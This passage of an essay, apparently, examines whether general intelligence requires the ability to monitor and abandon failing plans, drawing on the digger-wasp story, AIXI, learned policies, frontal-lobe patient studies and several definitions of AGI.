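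Later studies were more systematic and also gave mixed results. Gerard Baerends got one species to repeat itself up to twenty times before it broke the loop. Walter Teschner confirmed this in 1959, but found that a related species stopped after three or four repetitions. In the most careful test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of each of 31 wasps to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

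Repeating the visit may also be sensible. Keijzer reports Teschner's observation that some wasps use the visit to turn round so that they can drag the prey in backwards. Brockmann thought the habit was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the nest. If a wasp can lose her prey by skipping the check, and repeating it takes a few seconds, she might do well to repeat it many times, just as a bold agent does well in a slowly changing Tileworld. The repetition looks like a failure to notice only because the observer knows that somebody is moving the cricket.

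Keijzer's correction doesn't refute the inference, because an argument about necessity could use an imaginary wasp. But it does remove the evidence that made the inference seem obvious. The real wasps also show that escaping from a loop takes very little cognitive ability. Ten escaped in Brockmann's study, and nobody would credit them with general intelligence. They may just have become less inclined to go in with each visit.

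Keijzer also notes that Wooldridge's apparent source, a popular biology book from 1931, mentions the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left it out, and cognitive scientists then retold his version for decades without checking it. They were certainly able to check and correct their beliefs, so if general intelligence requires the ability to notice one's own errors, it can't require using that ability every time.

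### AIXI, an agent without a plan to monitor

AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, is the clearest challenge to the claim that every intelligent agent must monitor its plans. It takes its place at the top of a scale on which Legg and Hutter score any agent π:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

The sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments matter most. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score.

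At every step AIXI does the following:

1. For each environment, it multiplies the starting weight 2^(−K(μ)) by the probability that this environment would have produced everything AIXI has observed so far, given the actions it took. The result is the environment's current weight, w(μ).
2. For each possible way of acting from now on, it works out the future reward it could expect in each environment, and adds these up using the current weights.
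3. It takes the first action of whichever way of acting has the highest total.

In symbols, with *h* for the whole history of observations, rewards and actions:

*next action = first action of the π that maximises Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ, h)*

Here V(π, μ, h) is the reward still to come after the history h. After AIXI acts and observes the result, it repeats the whole calculation.

Suppose a much smaller agent of this kind has only two hypotheses about the pricing bug. The cache hypothesis is two bits shorter than the database hypothesis, so it starts with four times the weight. The agent can change the cache settings or the database query, and each change to the one at fault has a 50% chance of fixing the bug. Each failed cache change halves the weight of the cache hypothesis, so the odds in its favour fall from 4:1 to 2:1 after one failure and 1:1 after two. After a third failure, the odds favour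 the database hypothesis, and the agent changes the query instead.

The agent has changed its approach without checking whether it was failing. It compared hypotheses about the shop but never assessed its own reasoning. AIXI does the same with every computable hypothesis at once, and it has no commitment that it could keep after the evidence turned against it.

Legg and Hutter's definition of general intelligence doesn't require monitoring, since AIXI gets the highest possible score without it. Some researchers use definitions that would exclude AIXI. Ricardo Gudwin wants to examine a system's internal structure as well as its behaviour, and Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter answer that putting resource limits into the definition is superfluous if every real machine has them anyway, and wrong if some future kind of computer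 escapes them. It would be odd to call such a computer unintelligent because it was too powerful. A definition could still include monitoring, but this would add a requirement beyond success, because AIXI succeeds without monitoring.

The usual reply is that nobody can build AIXI. No program can calculate K(μ) for every environment, and Legg and Hutter note that even if one could, working out the expected rewards would be infeasible in practice. Any version that runs on a real computer has to ignore most hypotheses and most possible futures, so something has to determine which ones it computes. AIXI is therefore not a counterexample to the claim about agents with limited time and computation, because it isn't such an agent.

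The reply doesn't prove that claim, however. A designer could settle the matter beforehand, for instance by having the machine always look 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter observe that looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that for every such limit there is a task that needs a higher one. This suggests why a fixed limit would work badly for a general agent. Such an agent would do better to vary how far it looks, but it could do that on a timetable, doubling the distance each time it fails to finish, much as restart schedules lengthen their runs without any check on progress. The case for monitoring in limited agents therefore rests on efficiency. A timetable wastes effort that a good monitor would save, and how much it wastes depends on the task. AIXI has no bearing on the practical claim about systems built by present methods.

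### A learned policy that switches by itself

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for any history it might have. Developers can train one by rewarding good results until the right actions become likely. Suppose a company trains an agent on 100,000 old bugs, with more reward for faster fixes. Given the pricing bug, the agent changes the cache settings three times and then opens the database query. No part of the program is dedicated to judging progress. The agent switches because switching at such points earned more reward in training.

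Whether this is a counterexample depends on what makes the agent switch. Legg and Hutter describe a simple game that rewards a player only for choosing a different action from last time. An agent that learns which action goes best with its current observation can't master the game, because every round looks the same, but an agent that keeps records of the last two rounds can. The debugging agent faces a similar problem. After each failed change it sees the same page with the old price, so if it acted only on the current page and never at random, it would make the same change forever. Random actions would eventually break the repetition, but only by luck. To switch reliably after repeated failure, the agent needs some record of its attempts, even if only a count.

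If that record affects what the agent does next, then the agent is using information about its work to control that work. This is most of what Nelson and Narens mean by monitoring and control, except that the same network does both and need not contain a separate meta level. Counting attempts is a minimal form of monitoring, though. One could test for more by giving the agent two runs with three failed fixes each, where the number of wrong prices falls from ten to two in the first run and stays at ten in the second. If the agent persists in the first run and changes approach in the second, it is responding to how the work is going, since an agent that only counted attempts would treat the runs alike. If it does the same on tasks unlike any it trained on, there is little reason to deny that it has the ability.

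Ruthenis would still object, because he holds that a general intelligence uses a learned habit only when some outer process has determined that the habit suits the situation. He says language models lack such a process. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although the variable probably never appeared in its training data. In his view, the model has inserted a new variable into a procedure it learned in training, and it can't make new procedures of its own. If he is right, a learned policy switches approaches only in ways that its training covered.

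That is a limit if the training covered little. But Ruthenis concedes that the models have learned so many procedures that it is very hard to find a problem they don't cover. He also concedes that it is hard to tell from the outside whether a system is generally intelligent. A policy with prepared responses for everything people do would have human breadth, however one described its inner workings.

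The extreme case is a machine that looks up every response in a table. The philosopher Ned Block used such a machine to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that if the table really let the machine succeed in a huge range of environments, they wouldn't care how it worked. Such a table would list the right action for each history and contain no monitoring. But it would be far too large to exist. If the machine receives one of ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^100 sequences of 100 observations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A policy that fits in a real computer has to treat many different histories alike. It could do this efficiently by grouping them by features such as "this method has failed several times and nothing is improving", which is already a judgement about how the work is going.

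The learned policy therefore does not refute the claim about limited agents if "the ability" means responding to how one's work is going. If it means having a separate component that monitors the rest, the learned policy is a plausible counterexample, and nobody has given an argument that rules it out. The practical claim depends on the same distinction. Present methods might produce the ability through training alone, so a system could need the ability without needing a separate monitor. Anyone whose definition requires two distinct levels can exclude the policy, but they would have to explain why the arrangement matters when the results are the same.

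If defenders of the limited-agent claim count every successful policy as having the ability "in another form", no possible system could prove them wrong. They need to say beforehand what an agent without the ability would look like. One candidate is an agent that does well across human tasks but switches plans only at random or on a fixed schedule, regardless of whether the current attempt is improving or hopeless.

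### Services that other people redirect

In K. Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", many AI systems each provide a service, and people or a scheduling program decide which to use. Together, the services might do anything a human workforce can do, even though none of them ever abandons its own task. Suppose the online shop has one service that repairs caches and another that repairs database queries. The cache service would keep changing settings forever, but a manager stops it after three failures and assigns the bug to the database service.

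The individual services aren't counterexamples, because a service like the cache can't redirect itself but isn't generally intelligent either. The collection is much more general, and it does abandon failing plans, because the scheduler or the manager stops them. Legg and Hutter argue similarly about the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who understands no Chinese follows instructions that produce fluent Chinese answers. They care whether the system as a whole has the abilities in question.

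If a scheduling program does the redirecting, the AI system as a whole has the ability. The scheduler doesn't need information about databases, only accurate reports of what has failed and a list of services to try. If the cache service keeps wrongly reporting that the bug is nearly fixed, the scheduler will leave it running, so the services may have to do some of the monitoring themselves.

If people redirect a system's plans, the ability belongs to the system and the people together. Deep Blue and its engineers could have learned to play by new rules, but nobody would conclude from this that Deep Blue was generally intelligent. The same standard applies to a collection of services that is useful only while people manage it. But a general intelligence need not be completely independent. As Johnson and colleagues point out, people leave much of their thinking to those around them. A colleague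 who asks the programmer "Have you looked at the query?" may save her hours of work, and she is no less intelligent for needing the hint. Her general competence would be in doubt only if she never changed course without one.

A harder case is a single service with very broad knowledge that can do almost any one-hour task as well as a human expert, but never changes its method partway through. Managers divide long projects into one-hour tasks and decide after each one what to do next. If general intelligence means breadth over short tasks, this service comes close to having it without being able to redirect itself. It would still fail at tasks where the obvious method is wrong, unless it happened to start with a better one. If general intelligence also includes finishing a month-long project alone, the service doesn't have it.

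The definitional claim therefore depends on which tasks the definition covers and where one draws the boundary of the system. The claim about limited agents still holds for the collection as a whole, because some part of it has to notice failures and reassign the work, but it doesn't follow that each part must be able to do so. The practical claim likewise holds for the whole system. A company might get broad competence from a present-day model that never reconsiders its plans, provided that the harness or a person does the reconsidering, but it couldn't leave that model to work alone.

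## Does human intelligence depend on these abilities?

Humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. If general intelligence requires the ability to drop a failing plan, people who lose that ability should also lose some of their intelligence. One might also expect people who are better at changing plans to be more intelligent. Psychologists have tested both ideas, often with card-sorting tests.

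The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test dates from the 1940s. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* (Kopp, Maldonado and colleagues, 2019) calls it the most popular test of executive functions. *Long-Term Cognitive Outcomes of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression*, a drug study that used the test, describes the usual procedure. The participant faces four cards showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. She matches each card from a deck to one of the four. The examiner doesn't tell her how to match them, only whether each attempt was right or wrong.

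Suppose her next card shows two red circles. It matches the triangle in colour, the stars in number and the blue circles in shape. If the hidden rule is colour, she is right only if she puts the card with the triangle. After ten correct matches in a row, the examiner changes the rule without telling her. She puts another red card with the triangle, and this time she is wrong.

Perseveration means continuing with the old rule after it has stopped working. Psychologists measure it by counting the wrong matches that would have been right under the previous rule. According to *Shared cognitive mechanisms of hypnotizability with executive functioning and information salience*, most people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, can learn the first rule but often struggle to give it up, even though the examiner keeps telling them they are wrong. The programmer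 behaved rather similarly during her morning with the cache, although her brain is healthy.

The test leaves out much of what the programmer has to do. The examiner judges every match, so the participant doesn't have to work out how she is doing. She also has only three rules to choose from. A short program could pass by keeping its rule after "right" and trying the next one after "wrong". Passing is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence, but people who fail may have lost something that general intelligence requires.

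### Frontal damage and IQ

In 1963 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported on patients who had a large part of the prefrontal cortex surgically removed on one side. On the card test, they often kept sorting by a rule after it had stopped working, although their IQs seemed unaffected. They appeared to have lost the ability to change course without losing their intelligence.

The result may have depended on the IQ test. Kopp and colleagues think Milner probably used an early Wechsler test. Critics have long complained that these tests gave too much weight to crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary) and too little to fluid intelligence. After brain surgery, a person may still know words they learned at school.

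Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, found that patients with frontal damage and high Wechsler IQs scored 20 to 60 points below those IQs on tests of fluid intelligence. Fluid tests are the most closely related to *g*, so Duncan and colleagues suggested that *g* may largely reflect what the frontal lobes do.

If frontal damage lowers fluid intelligence, that loss might explain why patients fail the card-sorting test. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) compared 44 patients, most of whom had had a stroke or tumour surgery, with 33 healthy people of similar age. Both groups had an average IQ of about 110, based on estimates of the patients' IQ before the damage. Everyone took the Culture Fair test, which measures fluid intelligence with timed puzzles about geometric figures,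 such as finding the odd one out. The 41 patients who had card-sorting results did worse on the cards than the healthy group, but the difference disappeared when patients were compared with healthy people who had the same fluid intelligence.

This is evidence against the view that a fluid-intelligence score is simply the sum of several separate executive functions. If the score depended equally on switching and memory, a patient whose injury harmed only switching could match a healthy person's score only by having a better memory, and would still do worse on the card task. Roca and colleagues found no such difference.

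In their version of the card test, however, the examiner announces each change of rule, so the patients had to find the new rule but never had to notice that the old one had stopped working. Kopp and colleagues found no significant difference between versions in how closely scores are related to IQ, but they had few studies to compare.

Matching people on fluid intelligence may also match them on the ability to drop a failed idea. Someone stuck on a visual puzzle tries one pattern, finds that it doesn't fit and looks for another. If the puzzles test this ability, people with equal scores will tend to be equally good at it. The result would then show that the ability and fluid intelligence are closely linked, but not which depends on the other.

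Fluid intelligence doesn't explain all of frontal patients' difficulties. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on fluid intelligence, but 1.30 below them on verbal fluency, the ability to quickly list many words of a given kind. The fluency gap remained after adjustment for fluid intelligence. This conflicts with *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014), which lists verbal fluency among the deficits that fluid intelligence entirely explains. But listing words doesn't require a change of plan, so the conflict doesn't directly undermine the card-sorting result.

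Such studies may also miss the worst effects of frontal damage. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* excluded 78 patients, including 60 who could not cope with the tests. Most of those 60 had very large frontal injuries.

### Good test scores and unfinished errands

The card test gives people one task at a time. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) studied how three patients whose head injuries had damaged the prefrontal cortex handled several. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal function. Yet all three had severe difficulty when they had to complete a number of simple tasks, such as errands in a shopping area, in 15 to 30 minutes. They typically spent too long on one task.

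Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't recall it later unless something around them prompted it. For example, a patient who planned to post a letter after buying bread would probably remember if she saw a postbox, but would have trouble remembering without one.

Shallice and Burgess's patients may also have lost fluid intelligence that their IQ tests did not detect. Roca and colleagues' second experiment makes it less likely that such a loss fully explains their difficulties. They gave 21 of their own patients and 25 healthy people the Hotel Task, which its designers had developed from one of Shallice and Burgess's tests. This time, fluid intelligence did not fully explain the patients' difficulties. The unexplained part seemed to be associated with damage at the front of the right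 frontal lobe, although 21 patients are too few to be confident about the location.

People can apparently lose some of their ability to switch between tasks and still reason well. There is weaker evidence that they can lose some of their ability to change rules within one task and still reason well. Stopping a video game because something else matters more may therefore depend on somewhat different abilities from dropping a wrong theory about a bug.

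Duncan and colleagues also described goal neglect, a failure in which a person can state a rule but makes no attempt to follow it. In their test, as *Binet's Error* describes it, pairs of letters and digits appear in rapid succession, and the participant has to report only the letters on the right, ignore the digits, and switch sides when a particular cue appears. People often fail to follow these instructions, even though the experimenters have checked that they understand and remember them. Duncan and colleagues designed the task for patients with frontal damage, but *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* notes that they also found goal neglect in the general population.

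*Inattention and task switching performance* summarises their explanation that a person doing a complex task needs a "task model", much the same as a task context, containing all the relevant facts and instructions. As the instructions multiply, they compete for limited mental capacity, and some stop affecting what the person does. The participant still knows the rule about switching sides, but the cue no longer makes her switch.

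The programmer might likewise tell a new colleague to drop any theory after three failed tests, then test her own for the twentieth time. She knows a good rule for redirecting her work but doesn't apply it. This case fits the proposal in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* that all tests of executive functions depend on keeping a goal active enough to guide behavior, and that some also require people to notice when the goal applies.

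### Differences between healthy people

Healthy people also differ in how well they switch between tasks or rules. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, gave 137 students nine tests, three for each of three executive functions:

- **Shifting** is another name for cognitive flexibility. In one test, students went down a list of numbers, adding three to one and subtracting three from the next.
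- **Inhibition** tests included the Stroop test, in which students had to name the colour of a word's letters when the word itself spelled a different colour.
- **Updating** is replacing old information in mind with new information. One test required students to remember the last four letters of a list as more letters appeared.

Miyake and colleagues estimated each ability from what its three tests had in common. The correlations between the three abilities ranged from .42 to .63, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the abilities overlap but are not the same. These estimates are rough, and the correlation between shifting and inhibition could plausibly be anywhere from .09 to .76. Students who were worse at shifting also made more perseverative errors on the card test, with a coefficient of .38. Adding inhibition and updating did not significantly improve the prediction of these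 errors.

*Not all executive functions are related to intelligence* (Friedman, Miyake and colleagues, 2006) used a similar design to test how the three functions relate to intelligence. Only updating significantly predicted fluid and crystallized intelligence, according to the review *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control*. The review also cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of .48 between intelligence and working memory capacity, the amount of information a person can hold and use at once. The correlation is considerably stronger in studies that estimate the underlying abilities from several tests.

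When the programmer gives up on the cache, she needs shifting to turn to the database and updating to replace what she had in mind about the cache. The findings don't show that intelligence helps her work on the new approach but not let go of the old one. Participants in Miyake and colleagues' shifting tests are told when to switch, and their scores measure how much time they lose by switching. They don't have to decide whether switching is a good idea. Someone could be slow at alternating between adding and subtracting and still be an excellent judge of when to abandon a plan. Friedman and colleagues conclude that intelligence tests don't equally assess all the executive abilities that intelligent behaviour probably needs.

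The card test at least requires people to work out the new rule. Kopp and colleagues combined results from 72 groups of people and found that those with higher full-scale IQs completed more rules (a correlation of .44) and made fewer perseverative errors (−.39). IQ accounts for about 19% of the variation in the number of rules completed, or about 36% after correcting for the unreliability of the tests, so most of the variation in card sorting is unrelated to differences in IQ. The correlation between perseverative errors and IQ was stronger among patients (−.49) than among healthy people (−.34), as one would expect if illness or injury often harms both abilities.

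Perseveration is related to IQ even though shifting is not. Shifting accounts for only about 14% of the variation in perseverative errors among the students Miyake and colleagues tested (a coefficient of .38), so something else that the card test requires, such as remembering which rules have already failed, could produce the link with IQ.

None of these tests measures how accurately people judge their own work. The study of older adults' "feeling of knowing" did measure accuracy, and linked it more closely to executive functions than to fluid intelligence. If the same is true of judging plans, a very intelligent person may still be bad at recognising that her plan is failing. But that study was about memory, so it is weak evidence about plans.

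### Is the ability part of intelligence?

Monitoring and redirecting might be part of what makes human intelligence general. Kovacs and Conway's (2016) process overlap theory could support this view. It holds that different mental tests draw on the same general-purpose executive processes, along with more specialised ones. Someone whose executive processes are weak will do somewhat worse on many kinds of test, which is why people's scores on different tests are related. On this theory, *g* is a result of the overlap and not an ability in its own right.

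*Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* uses reaction-time tasks to test whether intelligence depends specifically on executive attention. Performance was more closely related to intelligence on tasks that demanded more executive attention, but also on tasks that only required more decisions. The simpler explanation is that performance becomes more closely related to intelligence as a task involves more processes, whether or not they are executive.

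Even if process overlap theory is right about *g*, it doesn't explain why people can do so many different things. If everyone had equally good executive processes, the correlations between tests would shrink, but nobody would become less versatile.

Monitoring and redirecting one's plans may instead be separate from intelligence but necessary for using it well in daily life. The best evidence for this comes from Shallice and Burgess's patients, who did well on intelligence tests but couldn't organise half an hour of simple tasks.

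Each view seems right about part of the ability. Finding a new rule for an unfamiliar puzzle is hard to separate from fluid intelligence. But people who still reason well can fail to move from one task to another unless someone prompts them. Whether they have lost some general intelligence depends on how the term is defined. By Legg and Hutter's definition they have, because they achieve their goals in fewer situations than before.

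But the patients don't show that a person could be generally intelligent without being able to change course at all. They spent too long on individual tasks, which is only a partial failure of this ability. They had also grown up with healthy brains and learned much of what they knew while they could still notice a mistake and try something else. Someone who had never been able to do that might have learned much less.

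A weak correlation between this ability and intelligence among healthy people also doesn't show that intelligence could do without it. Small differences in eyesight probably have little to do with how well licensed drivers drive, but a blind person can't drive a car. Nearly all healthy students can change their approach when they have to, so the remaining differences between them may matter little.

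### Why the evidence is indirect

All these findings come from human brains. Roca and colleagues describe imaging studies in which tests of fluid intelligence activate particular regions of the frontal and parietal lobes that many other demanding tasks also activate. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, studied how the location of brain damage affects fluid intelligence. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*, they found impairment mostly in patients with damage to the right frontal lobe. One injury can therefore harm both reasoning and the ability to change course because the two use the same tissue or just neighboring tissue. Neither ability has to depend on the other, and a machine could implement them separately.

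An injury also removes part of a mind that developed with that part in place. A mind that never had a separate way of monitoring its plans might have developed another way to cope.

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they have to pick a theory and later decide whether to drop it. AI agents have different limits. An agent might keep a record of a hundred failed attempts in its context window, or work on ten theories at the same time. Humans are only one kind of limited mind, so their example can't show that every limited mind must deal with failing plans the same way.

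Test scores can also mean different things for people and machines. People who do well on the Culture Fair puzzles are usually good at other kinds of reasoning, because these abilities are correlated in humans. That correlation may not hold in a language model, so even a perfect score on the card test wouldn't show that the model can detect when its own plan is failing.

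## Do these abilities belong to intelligence or to agency?

One could say that the injuries of Shallice and Burgess's patients spared their intelligence but damaged their agency, meaning their ability to pursue goals by acting. People make a similar distinction for machines. A general intelligence would need to monitor and redirect its plans if these abilities belong to intelligence, but if they belong to agency, a developer could perhaps build one without them, such as a system that answers any question but never runs a project.

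### Where definitions of AGI put the ability

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term AGI to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the same term in 2001 for a book that Goertzel and Pennachin published in 2007. The book's definition includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". A system that could do any job without ever noticing its own mistakes, if one is possible, would fit Gubrud's description but not Goertzel and Pennachin's. The definition that Legg himself published with Hutter in 2007 leaves out self-control and counts only how well an agent achieves its goals.

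Burnell, Legg and colleagues wrote a framework for Google DeepMind that lists ten faculties they think a general intelligence needs. Two are metacognition and executive functions, and the others are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, problem solving and social cognition.

The framework divides the abilities the programmer needs among several faculties. It lists monitoring and redirecting under metacognition, with a note that redirecting is sometimes considered an executive function. It lists cognitive flexibility under executive functions, and forgetting details that no longer matter under memory. No entry specifically covers deciding to abandon a plan. The closest is problem solving, which includes overcoming obstacles, but its five listed steps end with carrying out the plan and don't include revising it.

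Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty probably can't do some real-world tasks that most people can do, though they say this still needs empirical support. They also say that a system that lags behind people in any faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. This second claim is close to a definition, because if human generality consists of these ten faculties, a system that lacks one falls short even if it can do every job.

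They compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and say that a system scoring below the median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses. This is a harsh standard, because half of the sample also scores below the median in metacognition. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median in all ten. The faculties are related, so the real share is larger, but most people probably score below the median in at least one. A below-median score in metacognition therefore can't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence.

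In their framework, Burnell and colleagues judge what a system does, not how it does it. An agent that had learned from 100,000 old bugs when to switch methods could get full marks without a separate monitor. The researchers also evaluate the whole system, including its harness. They accept the awkward result that a model seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator.

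They also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities. The programmer can drop a theory, but she didn't do so all morning. That could be a weakness in metacognition or just a tendency to persist, and a single test wouldn't show which. The framework's public announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), listed metacognition and executive functions among the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing and offered prizes for new tests.

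Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a different list. They count an AI as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their ten equally weighted components come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests. Metacognition isn't one of the ten. Rule-switching, which they call "adaptation" and illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, is part of the on-the-spot reasoning component and is worth 1% of the total score. The language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it, with total scores of 27% and 57% respectively.

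The definition strictly requires rule-switching, because only a score of 100% counts as AGI, but a system that couldn't switch rules could still score 99%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a system's strengths hide the complete absence of a faculty. Fourati uses a family of averages instead:

*AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)*

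Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n components. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula gives the geometric mean when p is 0 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati's final measure is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1. Fourati puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58% and its score on this measure at 24%. GPT-5's main weakness is long-term memory storage, where it scored zero.

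This stricter measure would barely fall if a system couldn't switch rules, though. Suppose a system is perfect at everything except adaptation. It scores 90% in on-the-spot reasoning and 100% in the other nine components, so its ordinary average is 99% and its harmonic mean is 98.9%. If adaptation were a separate eleventh component, a zero in it would bring Fourati's measure below 50%. The result depends on how the abilities are divided into components, and neither paper measures how much a system that can't switch rules would struggle with real work.

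A definition can also leave out agency. According to Burnell and colleagues, Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework, by Morris and colleagues, covers how capable and how general a system is. In principle, a system could do well on both while people chose everything it worked on.

### Flexible replanning as part of agency

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, treats being goal-directed as something beyond being intelligent. It involves six traits:

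- self-awareness, or understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
- planning, or considering many possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism, or choosing between plans by their outcomes
- scale, or taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future
- coherence, or being internally united behind the chosen plan
- flexibility, or adapting plans as circumstances change

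A system can have a lot of one trait and little of another. One of Ngo's examples is a GPS navigator, which often reroutes drivers around congestion but has at most a little of the other traits. An AI could also be highly intelligent but inflexible, perhaps because its first plan was nearly always good enough in training. Or many AIs might together make a plan that none of them could rethink alone.

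Ngo argues that training has to select for agency, because it doesn't emerge automatically in a highly intelligent system. He cites as evidence Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. Scientific reasoning might therefore be easier to build than goals and desires, which evolved much earlier. Ngo could imagine language models that answer questions no human can but have none of the six traits.

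He also gives the case against this. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to achieve goals in an open-ended world, and an AI that learns in a similar setting will do better if it plans ahead and adapts. Agentic systems are also more useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to build them.

The best evidence for Ngo's view would be a model that kept getting better at answering hard questions but got no better at changing its plans until someone trained it to. Today's models can't provide a clean test because developers trained them to work through problems at length and to act through tools, without waiting to see whether agency would emerge.

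Ngo's definition of flexibility also doesn't quite fit the programmer, because it is about changing circumstances and her theory was wrong from the start. A system that only answers questions can also start with the wrong approach. If it tries to prove a theorem by one method and makes no progress, it has to drop that method, even though it has no project to run and nothing in the world has changed. This kind of redirecting seems to be part of solving hard problems, whether or not the solver is much of an agent. One could reply that a system working on a proof is already an agent to a small degree. That would fit Bratman's view that keeping track of one's success is part of intending something.

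### Does all reasoning aim at a goal?

Ruthenis goes further than that reply, arguing in his 2023 essay that every step of general reasoning is a step toward some outcome. A general intelligence can pursue almost any goal, so it doesn't need a fixed one, but it needs some objective each time it reasons, just as a search needs a target. On this view, nobody can build a general intelligence that isn't goal-directed.

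If Ruthenis is right, every general reasoner has an objective it could measure its progress against, but it might not do so. The objective can be tiny, such as finding the value of 3 + 5, and a system with only tiny objectives has hardly any of what Ngo calls scale. The argument therefore supports a minimal kind of goal-directedness. It doesn't show that a general intelligence must keep one goal for months or interrupt one task for the sake of another.

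Ruthenis also believes that generality is all or nothing. He compares it to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. A machine either has this ability or lacks it, and even very simple machines can have it. Ruthenis thinks minds have a similar threshold, and that a mind that crosses it can model any situation and use that model to plan. He allows that such a mind might be weak at first, because it would still rely mostly on older habits.

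Some readers of the essay questioned the comparison. One pointed out that ordinary computers passed the Turing threshold decades ago and that researchers have combined them with planning programs in many ways, without a sudden leap in ability. Another predicted that a good test would show language models gradually gaining the ability to solve new problems.

A third reader suggested that steady progress could look like a threshold. The sum a + ar + ar² + … equals a / (1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1, so equal increases in r raise it by larger and larger amounts. It is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1.

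Redirecting could work the same way. Suppose an agent on a long project gets past each obstacle with probability r, independently of the others, and stops at the first one it can't get past. On average it meets 1 / (1 − r) obstacles, including the one that stops it. An agent that recovers half the time meets two, one that recovers 90% of the time meets ten, and one that recovers 99% of the time meets a hundred. An agent that improves from 90% to 99% can therefore complete projects ten times as long, so it might seem to have suddenly acquired a new ability. The recovery rate itself would have to jump on many unrelated kinds of task at once to support Ruthenis's view.

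His other worry was that language models might be in an "agency overhang". They were already very capable, although nobody had trained them to be deeply goal-directed. If training produced even a little general intelligence, the system could draw on all that capability and might far exceed human level within a few steps of a single training run. Developers have since trained models to pursue goals over long tasks, and no such jump is known. Ruthenis could answer that general intelligence hasn't formed yet. But he concedes that general intelligence is hard to detect from outside, so that answer would be hard to test.

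Kaarel, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that general intelligence is a definite thing. In *general intelligence is not that definite*, Kaarel describes human thinking as a huge and growing collection of tools, such as words, mathematical concepts and research methods. No principle determines how many tools make a mind general. Kaarel also objects to calling a mind general once it can improve its own way of thinking, because people do this with much the same thinking they use for everything else. A mathematician repairing a failed proof, for example, is both thinking about her own thinking and doing ordinary mathematics.

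If this is right, monitoring isn't a separate faculty that a designer could leave out. Kaarel also thinks that a system restricted to a fixed set of ideas would be crippled, and would probably get nowhere with serious mathematics without an impossible amount of computing power. This is another argument that a limited agent must be able to redirect its thinking, though Kaarel calls the argument's strongest version only plausible.

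Nelson and Narens's two levels are compatible with this view, because a person can use the same kind of thinking on a proof and then on the reasons it failed. Shallice and Burgess's patients are harder to explain, because they reasoned well but struggled to organise a few errands. If managing one's work were only more of the same thinking, they should have been able to do it. But they apparently had trouble remembering their intentions without a prompt, so their reasoning may not have been at fault. Kaarel also admits that being good at different things seems to have some unity, which fits poorly with the idea of a loose collection of tools.

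Uneven progress would favour Kaarel's view, for example if a model learned to abandon hopeless proofs years before it learned to abandon hopeless business plans. Ruthenis would expect the two abilities to appear together, since both would come from one general mechanism.

### Executive function added from outside

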